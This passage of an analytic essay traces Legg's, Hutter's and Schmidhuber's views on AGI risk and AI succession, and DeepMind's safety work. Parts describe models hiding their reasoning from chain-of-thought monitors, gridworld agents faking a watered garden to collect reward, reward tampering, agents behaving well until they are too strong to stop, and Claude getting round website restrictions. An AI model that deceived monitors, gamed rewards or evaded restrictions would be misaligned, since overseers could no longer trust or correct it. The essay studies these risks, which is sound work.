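The plan leaves enough time only if a promising design is slow enough to become dangerous. Suppose that making a design safe takes five years of work, and that researchers can do two years of that work in advance. If the design takes four years to become dangerous, they have a year to spare. If it takes one, they are two years short. Legg's Halloween scenario, from the same year as the blog post, was like the second case. His plan makes sense if progress is gradual, as he now expects, but it fitted his 2009 forecasts rather badly.

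The leading team might also refuse to change course. A parent organisation could threaten to cut off its own teams' funding, but it could not do this to other teams. If there were five leading teams and each had an 80 per cent chance of stopping for safety when asked, the chance that all five would stop would be 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

Ben Goertzel, whom Legg had known since before the term "AGI" caught on, reached a similar position. He had held the title of director of research at the Institute while it helped fund his software project, OpenCog. In an October 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, he attacked what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that this could happen but had never seen a clear argument that it was likely. He suspected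 that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable, and he thought human values were too vague to turn into the exact goal that a proof requires.

He wanted researchers to build simple systems such as "artificial toddlers" and robot maids, and to study their ethics alongside their thinking. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong. But later in the same essay he wrote that the human race is "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If that is true, pausing is not really an option, though people would need it if the experiments went badly.

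### Schmidhuber's objection to guarantees

Schmidhuber did not deny that somebody could build a friendly machine, but he thought any attempt to ensure that there would be *only* friendly machines was "doomed". His own Gödel machine would keep whatever goal its designer gave it, friendly or not. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he imagined somebody posting the recipe for a practical self-improving AI as code "into which one can plug arbitrary utility functions". A proof that the machine was safe with one goal would not protect against a user who plugged in another.

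One reader agreed with the reasoning but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not gone on to conclude that anyone who found such a recipe should not publish it. The reader suspected that academics would find refusing to publish unthinkable, and that this could be very dangerous.

Secrecy would certainly delay other groups, but perhaps not by much. Suppose three other groups are working on the problem and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding the recipe in a given year. The chance that at least one finds it that year is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Something like this happened with language models. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the details of how it built GPT-4, and several rivals had comparable models within about a year.

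The Singularity Institute's more ambitious answer was that a friendly first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building dangerous ones. Schmidhuber could not easily dismiss this, since he thought very rapid self-improvement likely, and a machine that improved that fast might have no rivals for a while. But the plan would require the friendly project to finish first and get everything right on the first attempt. It would also give one machine control over what everyone else may build, which many people would consider a danger in itself.

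He also asked which values are good and answered that "the survivors will define this in hindsight", because only survivors promote their values. None of these replies addresses that remark. He may be right about what the survivors would say, but that gives people alive now no reason to leave the choice to them.

### Hutter's equations

Hutter's theory offers a partial way out of Legg's circle. AIXI is an exact description of an ideal agent, so theorists can study what such an agent would do before anyone builds one. In 2011, the year Legg told Kruel that abstract analysis would be shaky, they were working out whether AIXI would falsify its own observations. In his 2023 grant proposal and his Sydney talk, Hutter treated the control of superintelligence as a difficult problem that can likewise be studied mathematically now.

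The theorems show what an agent with a given goal would do, but not which goal a particular training method will produce, so Legg's complaint still applies to that question. The theorem most relevant to current practice concerns the penalty that keeps a language model close to human writing. It appeared in 2024, after developers had been using such penalties for years. Hutter and his co-authors could prove it without a superintelligent machine, but only after somebody had invented the method. Legg had allowed for such work when he said that some theoretical questions were worth considering early.

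### What came first in practice

The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, never got the theory it wanted. In 2020 it announced that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed, and by 2024 it was mostly trying to persuade the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligence. This is consistent with its original view that safety has to come first, since if nobody can work out how to make the machine safe, the remaining option is not to build it. The failure of one small institute is weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

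Practical methods came with working systems, as Legg had expected. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. The method requires a model whose answers are already worth comparing, so it would have been of little use for making a language model safe in 2009.

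Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have moved in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, reports that their team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making AGI go well and measures its progress by experiment.

In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety, defended this way of working. He argued that researchers can already practise on the underlying difficulties, such as supervising systems more capable than themselves, and will probably see problems coming. He accepted that methods might not carry over once AIs become powerful enough to take control. Wiblin replied that success with present systems is not strong evidence about superhuman ones. Yudkowsky had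 made the same objection to Hibbard, and seventeen years of experiments have not settled it because nobody has yet had a superhuman system to test.

### Reading the machines' reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the best example of a method that nobody could have planned. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another AI can read it and look for signs of deception. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising but imperfect opportunity, since some misbehaviour would still escape notice. They warned that it might also be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Legg and his DeepMind colleague Anca Dragan are among the paper's many co-authors.

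The fragility showed within about a year, when safety researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

Shah and Dragan responded in September 2026 with *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute. They argue that developers must try to keep AI reasoning visible. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that they describe Astra as part of a worrying decline in transparency, say that competition may weaken companies' incentive to reverse it, and see a role for regulation.

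Competition could have this effect if, for example, keeping a model's reasoning readable made the model 5 per cent slower. Customers would notice the delay, but not a deception that a monitor caught before it reached them. A company that kept its model's reasoning readable when its competitors did not would therefore lose business. A rule that applied to every company would leave none of them at a disadvantage.

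Shah and Dragan think the industry can keep building more capable models if it includes transparency from the design stage. This requires more foresight than Legg's 2009 plan, in which concentrated work on safety began after a team had a promising design. It requires much less than the Singularity Institute asked for, because transparency only makes a model's misbehavior easier to catch.

The two work for one of OpenAI's main competitors, so they have an interest in criticising Astra. But OpenAI's own chief scientist, Pachocki, largely agrees with them. His *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reliability of this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He says this is partly because models are getting better at manipulating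 their own reasoning, and partly because the reasoning now blends with conversation that OpenAI has to supervise. Supervision can make monitoring even less reliable, because a model that developers penalise for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not sell models, found the same trend in tests it ran before models were released. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems easy to monitor are weakening, and states that alignment is not solved.

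Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. But the harder they are to monitor, the harder it is to establish that they are safer. Suppose an old model and a new one each misbehave 100 times in a million tasks, and monitors catch 90 cases with the old model and 60 with the new one. Recorded misbehaviour would fall by a third even though the actual rate had not changed.

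So the critics of late safety work were right that a method that depends on how one generation of machines happens to work can stop working with the next. Legg's argument does not address this. Shah had told Wiblin that he expected this kind of monitoring to last four or five years, as a median estimate. A decline after nine months does not refute his estimate, since a weaker method may still be useful, but it leaves less time to find a replacement.

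### Whether the leading teams will stop

Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's safety team was "fully in the midgame" and concentrating more on getting its methods into products. This resembles the change of focus Legg had planned for when a team made serious progress, though he had not planned for several companies to reach that point together, with no parent organisation above them.

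People at those companies do not seem to expect any one company to slow down alone. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. DW11 noted at the time, in *DW11's Shortform* (2026), that the signatories included Pachocki, a few of Anthropic's cofounders and Meta's chief scientist, but no chief executives. In his interview with Wiblin, Shah expected safety research to largely keep up with AI capabilities even during an intelligence explosion, but governance to fall behind.

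Legg, who thought Amodei's proposal for slower releases was worth considering, is one of the DeepMind Institute's three directors. The institute's launch essay lists "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" among its concerns, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

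## Whether being replaced by machines would be a catastrophe

Legg and Schmidhuber could agree about everything superintelligent machines will do and still disagree about whether the outcome would be a catastrophe, because they differ on what is valuable.

Legg treats human extinction as a harm, but he does not argue for this in his thesis or in his answers to Kruel. Kruel assumed it in his questions, where he labelled extinction "negative" and human suffering "extremely negative". He also asked which risk would do the most damage to the expert's own long-term goals, so when Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", he was ranking it by its threat to his own goals. The lack of an argument is not a serious fault, since few people need a theory to object to everyone dying within a year, but it leaves Legg without a reply to anyone who thinks that machines could more than make up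 for the loss.

### How the definition changes the answer

The usual definition of existential risk includes human extinction, regardless of what follows. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formal definition, in a 2002 paper, covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Machines that people built on Earth would also be Earth-originating intelligent life, so a flourishing machine civilisation might fulfil that potential even if no humans were left. Bostrom was not entirely consistent, since the paper's summary refers to "our extinction".

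| Outcome | Human extinction, or loss of humanity's potential | Bostrom's formal definition |
|---|---|---|
| People die out and conscious machines thrive | Catastrophe | Probably not |
| People die out and machines that feel nothing fill the galaxy | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, if "potential" means a future worth having |
| People live comfortably, but machines decide everything for ever | Catastrophe | Probably not, if the machines thrive |
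| Everyone becomes software and the biological species ends | Depends on whether the software is still human | Probably not |

The probability of an existential catastrophe can depend on how the term is defined. Legg's range for human extinction after badly built AI is 5 to 50 per cent. Someone who thought the machines would then have an even chance of building a flourishing civilisation would count only half of those cases as existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense, which gives 2.5 to 25 per cent. All eight billion people would die in the excluded cases too. Two people could therefore publish different estimates while expecting the same events.

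Under Bostrom's definition, some machine civilisations would still be existential catastrophes. In 2002 he counted as an existential risk a future in which intelligent life continues but evolution gradually removes what people value. Hutter's society of agents competing for resources might be an example. Hutter expected that it would "neither be heaven nor hell" for its members, since the winners would enjoy the fight and the losers would hate it.

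### Pride in a process larger than humanity

Schmidhuber defends a future led by machines mainly by arguing that people should be proud to start it. "We should be proud of being part of a grand process," he told an audience in 2016, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2016*. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he wrote that human civilisation is an important step, but not the last, on the universe's path towards higher complexity, and compared the next step to the invention of life. The same year, he told Deutsche Telekom that he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him, and that it might not be desirable for humans to stay at the summit of creation.

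This makes complexity the thing to be proud of, but Schmidhuber does not define it. He cannot simply mean the length of the shortest description, because white noise scores highest on that and his own curious agents assign it no value, so he presumably means some kind of organised structure. But a tax code can become more organised and intricate without becoming better, and a galaxy full of factories could have far more structure than the Earth without containing anyone who enjoyed being there.

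Smallpox was natural and still a catastrophe, so calling the change natural, as Schmidhuber did to Deutsche Telekom, doesn't settle whether it would be one. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* he says that the universe "wants to make its next step". He needs evidence that the universe has preferences if he means this literally, and if it is a figure of speech, it gives people no reason to want the same thing.

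Other defenders of AI succession, the view that machines may acceptably replace humans as the leading intelligent beings, compare AIs to children. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 of a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and said that this would not be oblivion. In a 1995 Wired interview, he spoke of building "robot children" suited to new conditions. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025) reports that Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning pioneer of reinforcement learning, asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

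The comparison with parents and children is a good answer to anyone who thinks that being surpassed is always humiliating, since parents are often delighted when their children outdo them. But parents do restrain their children, and societies lock up adults who are dangerous enough. Parents can also count on their children having roughly human feelings, which nobody can assume about a machine.

When Sutton made his case to Patel in September 2025, Patel replied that kinship is little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and people would still be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton had already said that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as something alien and horrifying. If this is a choice, someone who chooses the second view has not made a mistake, and comparing AIs to offspring cannot show that they should welcome the machines.

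### Letting the survivors define "good"

Schmidhuber also says in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that the survivors will decide in hindsight which values are "good".

This prediction is plausible, because a society of machines that had won by copying themselves would probably approve of copying. But winners do not always approve of how they won. Many descendants of European settlers now condemn the conquests that gave their families land.

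The claim fails as a reason to approve of the survivors' values. Suppose one group of machines lives for discovery, another only makes copies of itself, and a solar flare happens to destroy one of them. If the survivors' opinion made their values good, whether discovery was better than copying would depend on which group the flare destroyed. Hutter notes that bacteria are also very successful at surviving and replicating. If only bacteria survived, nobody would be left to define what is good.

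Schmidhuber's remark also doesn't help anyone decide what to do now, because someone who fully accepted it could use it to defend either building the machines or stopping them. If governments banned superintelligence and humans lasted another million years, humans would be the survivors, and they would probably say the ban had been good.

The claim that only the survivors can say what was good is also hard to combine with Schmidhuber's call for pride, because it implies that people alive today cannot yet know that they have anything to be proud of. He must be judging the future by values he already holds, including complexity and the spread of intelligence, and other people can judge it by theirs.

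Perhaps he only means that no values are objectively correct. Hutter comes close to saying this when he calls what is desirable "necessarily subjective". But then the survivors' values have no special authority either, and people need not defer to them in advance.

### Minds that are cheap to copy

In his 2012 article, Hutter argues that people and machines would have less motivation to value the life of a software mind, and he expects this to happen well before any singularity. He thinks that societies value life partly because producing, raising and replacing a person takes a lot of resources, and that individuals value their own lives because evolution selects organisms that do. A software mind could be copied as easily as a file, using some memory and computing time.

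Hutter points out that machines made physical labour less valuable, and that printing and then electronic files did the same to written knowledge. He also compares life to a computer game, where players care less about losing a life because they can restart. He expects governments to stop paying his salary once they can get the same research from a digital version of him. He adds that someone with a backup from yesterday might try a dangerous sport, because they would lose at most a day.

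These examples support the prediction that people would treat software minds carelessly. But Hutter goes further and says that it "may be ethically acceptable" to freeze, modify or even kill AIs at will if they are abundant or have backups. That does not follow from their being cheap to replace, because price reflects how scarce something is, not its moral worth. A child's life, for example, is not worth less because the child has an identical twin.

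Backups make some harms less serious, but not all. If somebody deletes a mind and restores yesterday's copy, the loss may be just a day of memories. But a backup does not undo pain that has already happened. If a laboratory put 1,000 copies through a painful hour and then deleted them, there would have been 1,000 hours of pain, however little the copies cost.

Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, and he predicts that individual lives will have little value. Together, these views imply a civilisation that treats conscious beings as disposable and may never pass laws against experimenting on them, though Hutter does not draw out this implication. It matters for anyone who hopes that machines would be worthy heirs, because a civilisation of conscious, brilliant beings could last a long time and still be a terrible place to live.

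### Whether anyone would be there to appreciate it

Many people who could accept successors in principle would still want to know what they were like. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that he would be more willing to accept AIs if they were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He doubts that all of these would come automatically. Consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. A group of cooperating copies of one model might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

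Alexander's point about curiosity applies to Schmidhuber's hopes. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it build better paperclip machines. Scientific achievement therefore does not show that a civilisation has anything else worth valuing, such as music or friendship. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". That is probably too strong, since a happy alien with strange morals would surely be worth something, but he is right to warn against assuming that an intelligent civilisation would also have these other things.

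Hutter tentatively suggests a more modest universal value, the survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe. Hardly anyone would object to that as a minimum, but it would be inadequate as the only standard, because one contented species could meet it while every other conscious being suffered.

Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious also gives people a reason to keep humanity going. Suppose somebody is 70 per cent sure that advanced machines would be conscious. Replacing all humans would then carry a 30 per cent chance of leaving no species able to appreciate anything. Keeping some humans alive would remove most of that risk, and if the machines only had to leave the Earth its sunlight, they would give up very little. So even someone who doesn't prefer humans to machines should be reluctant to let humans die out before anyone can tell whether the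 machines feel anything.

Defenders of succession have a good reply to people who reject it under all circumstances. If happiness or understanding is what makes a life valuable, a machine could in principle have more of it than any human. Anyone who still prefers humans must say that being human matters in itself. Sutton said in an article quoted on Slashdot that he does not think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". But people can be attached to humanity without caring about DNA, just as parents can value happiness and still refuse to exchange their daughter for a happier child.

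### Consent, and succession without extinction

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. His steps were that no government or organisation can decide for all humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four steps, but they do not show that succession would be good, and Sutton himself said the outcome could be bad.

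His first step also raises the question of consent, because if nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can consent to its replacement. Schmidhuber is free to try to replace himself, but most other people have not agreed to be replaced.

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that few people think humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". It also reports the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Google's cofounder Larry Page defended digital life in 2015 as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

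Sutton pointed out to Patel that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. That is true, but most people would consider it a defect of the present world rather than a precedent. A better reply is that no generation consents to the one that replaces it. This reply works if succession means that people live out their lives and choose to have fewer children, but not if machines kill them or take what they need to live.

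Humans could be replaced as the leading species without going extinct. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the paper Hutter was answering, lists four possibilities for humans: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, and integration with them. Schmidhuber's forecast, in which the machines mostly leave for space, is closest to isolation.

According to The Futurist (1999), Moravec expected robots to do all the work by as early as 2050 and to give people unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure. He also thought that people might end up like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets. Many would prefer that to death, but people would then have no say over where they could live, and the robots could later decide to stop protecting them.

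Hutter thinks humans could integrate with machines without dying, because he is confident that uploading a human mind would preserve its identity and consciousness. But Schmidhuber wrote in Scientific American that uploaded minds would eventually have to change "beyond recognition" to compete with other AIs. A person might be free to refuse each upgrade. If refusing meant falling too far behind to afford computing time, though, few could refuse for long, and after many upgrades the resulting mind might have little in common with the person who agreed to the first.

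Sutton told Patel that people should want change to be "voluntary rather than imposed", and called this very important. Most critics of succession would agree, but a right to refuse protects people only if they can still enforce it against beings more powerful than themselves. Enforcing it requires some of the control over AIs that Sutton doubts people should want.

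## How the views shaped DeepMind, the Canberra group and the Swiss institutes

Legg cofounded DeepMind, Hutter became a professor in Canberra, and Schmidhuber directed IDSIA and later an AI programme in Saudi Arabia, so all three had some say in what other researchers worked on. Legg's fear of extinction visibly affected how DeepMind recruited, and several students entered AI safety research through Hutter's theory. There is much less evidence that anyone's view of extinction changed what a company built or released.

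### Legg's conversations with job candidates

Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and the activist Mustafa Suleyman. In *From academia to industry*, Legg names Peter Thiel and Elon Musk among its early investors. Google bought the company in 2014.

When interviewing applicants, Legg often talked about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose. He told TIME he wanted to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject "completely bonkers" and he valued the ability to think beyond the current state of the art.

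Lila Ibrahim, a technology executive who had spent many years at Intel, had more than 50 hours of interviews in 2017 before becoming DeepMind's chief operating officer. TIME reports that her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future. She did not name Legg when she described the interviews to Will Henshall, but she remembered how severe the risks had seemed. "I have twin daughters," she said. "I kept thinking: Can I tuck them in at night?" She took the job because she thought the opportunities outweighed the risks.

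She still talks about the subject much as Legg did in 2011. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reports that in August 2026 she, by then DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, put the chance of extinction at "not zero" and said that anything more exact would be a guess. She added that not discussing existential risk would be irresponsible. Her case is the best evidence that Legg changed what somebody at DeepMind thought, but she is only one person, and many others became worried without meeting him.

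Raising extinction in a job interview also affects who joins. Of 100 applicants, for example, 50 might think AGI is nonsense, 35 might take the danger seriously but want to help build it anyway, and 15 might think nobody should build it. If Legg rejected the 50 and the 15 declined the job, only the 35 would join. They would be more willing than most people to discuss the risk, but less likely to conclude that the company should close.

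By 2023 Legg had also started an internal AGI community with about 600 members, roughly a quarter of DeepMind's staff. They presented ideas to one another and listened to outside speakers. Legg described them as "passionate about AGI", which could include people who were not worried about its risks.

### The safety papers Legg signed

TIME reported in 2023 that Legg led DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. From 2017 he co-authored many of the team's papers. One of the first, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, came from a collaboration with OpenAI and established reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip. Making the comparisons took one person less than an hour.

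*AI Safety Gridworlds*, from the same year, gave agents eight small tests on a grid of squares. In each test, the agent received a reward, while a separate score, hidden from the agent, measured what the researchers wanted. In one test, the agent had to water tomatoes, but it could also stand on a square that made every tomato look watered. Two standard learning programs found the square and collected high rewards while the tomatoes dried out. This test is a very simple version of the delusion box that Ring and Orseau described in 2011. At least four of the paper's eight authors had worked on AIXI or its variants: Legg, Orseau, and Hutter's former students Jan Leike and Tom Everitt.

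The mathematics that the three researchers shared affected what DeepMind's safety team studied. Legg and Hutter co-wrote a 2017 paper with Everitt and others on agents that receive corrupted rewards. In 2018 Legg co-wrote a paper on penalising agents for irreversible side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal, and another on using AI assistants to help people judge work that is too complicated for them to check alone. Between 2019 and 2021 he and Everitt wrote about using diagrams of cause and effect to identify when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward.

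The longest paper in the series, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, came out in April 2025 and is 145 pages long. Its authors consider it "plausible" that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). NewsX, which names Legg as a co-author, reports that they include threats that could "permanently destroy humanity" among the possible severe harms. They sort the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural problems, and concentrate on the first two. They also say that a company such as Google should not decide alone which harms count as severe.

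Legg's concern had thus become part of the company's published plans. It is hard to say how much of this was his doing, because the paper has 30 authors and listing a senior researcher can mean anything from close supervision to general approval. But DeepMind's safety team described him in 2024 as its executive sponsor, the senior manager who supports a team within the company, so he has a documented part in keeping the work going.

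The effect on products is less clear. Just before Google released its first Gemini model in 2023, Legg told TIME that the company was using much the same alignment techniques as everyone else. He thought it might need "more interesting" ones a generation or two later. So by then, six years of safety papers had not made Google's leading model noticeably different from its competitors'.

### The cofounders, Google and outside pressure

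Legg's co-founders also talked about safety. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman called the safety and ethics of AI "an important topic we should all be thinking about very seriously". All three signed the essay, so it is poor evidence for any one founder's influence. They also shared the ambition to build AGI. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis nervously announcing it at a conference in August 2010.

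The founders tried to address their concerns in the terms of the sale. According to press reports in 2014, Google had agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. But Google never published a list of the board's members, and in 2021 it ended talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its laboratories. In February 2025 it dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The terms of the sale may have helped safety research inside the company, but they did not leave the founders in control.

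Legg's concern about AI risk had hardly changed in years, so outside pressure better explains the timing of some of DeepMind's commitments. In May 2024, DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require extra precautions. Anthropic had published a similar policy eight months earlier, and governments were about to meet for an AI summit in Seoul.

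The record in April 2025 was also mixed. DeepMind's 145-page paper set out a detailed plan for machines that did not exist yet. Less than two weeks after covering it, Fortune reported that Google had released the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model itself. People were already using the model, but outsiders were still waiting for details about it. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a promise it had made in Seoul, but Google denied this.

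DeepMind had also been wary of being linked to the strongest warnings. Hutter was working there in 2022 when he, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne published their argument that an advanced reward-maximiser would probably cause a catastrophe. Vice reported that DeepMind asked its technology site, Motherboard, to remove the company's name from its article and said that the paper had listed the affiliation in "error". Hutter also had a post at the Australian National University (ANU), so the listing may indeed have been an error. Still, the episode shows that a company can employ a researcher who warns of extinction without endorsing the warning. Eight months later, DeepMind's leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

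### The DeepMind Institute

Legg has a more public part in the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026. He directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and is also its managing editor. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the institute aims to make academic research accessible to the public and present a range of views. The directors wrote that contributors "will not always agree" and would probably change their minds as they learned more.

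Only part of the first set of essays is about losing control of AI. In one essay, Shah and Dragan argue for keeping AI reasoning readable, and in another, Hassabis proposes a way to test the most advanced models. The others include an assessment of 11 economic policies and an essay on "a new utopianism". The set covers a broader range of subjects than Legg's early writing, in which extinction was the main danger. As managing editor, Legg presumably helped to choose the essays, but he shares the direction with two colleagues.

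The DeepMind Institute calls itself a platform and says its essays are "conversation starters" and not Google's official view. Its authors can therefore disagree with the company, which is free to ignore them. They can persuade the people who decide when to release a model, but the institute has no announced power to delay a release.

The founders' position had also changed. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to take a more advisory role, amid delayed models, prominent departures and reports of low morale. He kept some influence as DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, a post he either took up then or already held, but neither he nor Legg now ran the company day to day.

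Legg's public emphasis had also shifted. In 2011 he feared that governments and large companies would secretly panic and start an arms race. When the institute opened, he told Curi that science is international and that "this is a global community advancing the frontier". That is closer to how he would like AI research to work than to the competition he had feared.

### Hutter's students in Canberra

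At ANU, Hutter taught his students both a theory of intelligent agents and its defects. His grant from the Future of Life Institute was meant to address several of these defects. AIXI does not model itself reliably or explore safely, and nobody knew how to give it goals that match human values. Hutter won the grant in the institute's 2018 round for AGI safety, although the grant's web page is dated 2023. His remark that the control problem might be the century's most significant existential risk therefore also dates from about 2018.

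The grant came too late to have prompted the group's papers on self-modification and corrupted rewards, which appeared in 2016 and 2017. By then Hutter had written about the dangers of superintelligence, and Nick Bostrom's book had made the subject more respectable. Hutter made the research possible, but other researchers' ideas also helped create interest in it. At least two of the group's papers, including the one on self-modification, grew out of workshops linked to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

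In 2018 Everitt and colleagues listed ANU among the prominent centres for AGI safety, beside groups at Oxford and Berkeley. They worked at ANU themselves, so their judgement was not independent. But the problems they listed as the Canberra group's focus, such as corrupted rewards, self-modification and getting machines to accept correction, match the group's publications.

Leike's 2016 doctoral thesis was mainly about how AIXI-like agents learn, and only partly about safety. Everitt's 2018 thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, was about safety throughout. Leike went to Oxford, then DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, while Everitt went to DeepMind. Cohen studied with Hutter, then took a doctorate at Oxford and moved to Berkeley. Daniel Filan, who co-wrote the self-modification paper, also went to Berkeley and started a podcast on research into existential risk from AI. Not all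 of Hutter's students chose safety. Tor Lattimore, for example, joined DeepMind and became known for his work on the mathematics of learning from trial and error.

Hutter eventually followed his students to DeepMind. Legg recruited him in 2019, according to TIME. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Marcus Hutter* lists him as a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor at ANU.

### How worried Leike, Everitt and Cohen are

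Cohen has given the bleakest account of the three. When his paper with Hutter and Osborne came out in 2022, he wrote that "under the conditions we have identified", "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely". The Independent's *‘Existential catastrophe’ caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns* quotes both phrases. Its headline omits the condition and adds "unavoidable", although Cohen was working on designs that would avoid the catastrophe.

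On the Future of Life Institute's page *Michael Cohen*, Cohen writes that "without special design choices", advanced agents are likely to take control of their own feedback, and that this would probably lead to the extinction of biological life. He does not give a percentage. In January 2023 he told a committee of the British parliament that superhuman AI could kill everyone. A year later, he and several colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

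Leike has been much more hopeful. In 2023, when he was leading an OpenAI project to align superintelligence within four years, he told Wiblin that his approach was "pretty likely going to work". He did not expect people to be able to judge a superintelligent machine's work directly, so he planned to build an AI about as good as the best human alignment researchers and have it do most of the remaining research. He thought people could check that AI's work because confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding it. For example, an AI assistant could search a large program for errors, and a person would need to look only at the lines it flagged.

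Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, notes that Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and this use of AI helpers. Legg co-authored the 2018 paper that set out the idea. Leike took the idea with him to OpenAI and, in 2024, to Anthropic.

OpenAI had promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, and Leike told Wiblin that the promise showed how serious the company was. But he resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

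In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. Anthropic's models had become much better behaved over six months of 2025, as measured by one AI that invents tempting situations and another that judges the responses. In one group of tests, which included threatening a model with shutdown, serious misbehaviour had fallen to almost nothing. But he called the present "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and said that aligning superintelligence remained unsolved. Later in 2026 Anthropic reported incidents in which Claude got round restrictions on real websites, which show that good results on one kind of test do not rule out other kinds of misbehaviour.

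A reader of the article raised a good objection to using AI to do the research. If three independent checkers each miss a given mistake 10 per cent of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. But three copies of the same model might all miss it for the same reason, so the chance of all three missing it could stay near one in ten. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes.

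Wikipedia's list of estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe gives Leike's as 10 to 90 per cent. Like Legg's 5 to 50 per cent, this range mostly shows how uncertain he is. It is compatible with both his optimism and a great deal of worry.

Everitt's published position is more cautious than either. He and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that AGI "could be catastrophic" if people did not know how to control it. They compared safety research to a city constructing earthquake-proof buildings even though an earthquake is unlikely. They gave no probability of disaster. They linked the theory directly to the danger, arguing that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence "measures what matters for control" because, when two agents with very different scores have incompatible goals, the one with the higher score will usually get its way. Everitt also co-wrote DeepMind's 2025 safety plan.

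All three learned the same mathematics, so it cannot explain why they differ. They disagree more about which machines developers will build and whether people will get useful warnings. Cohen starts from an agent that plans far ahead to secure its reward and might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Leike starts from language models that his colleagues can test and retrain every few months. Their jobs may also have influenced them, since Leike has worked for companies that build advanced models and Cohen has worked at universities. But people also choose employers that suit their existing views.

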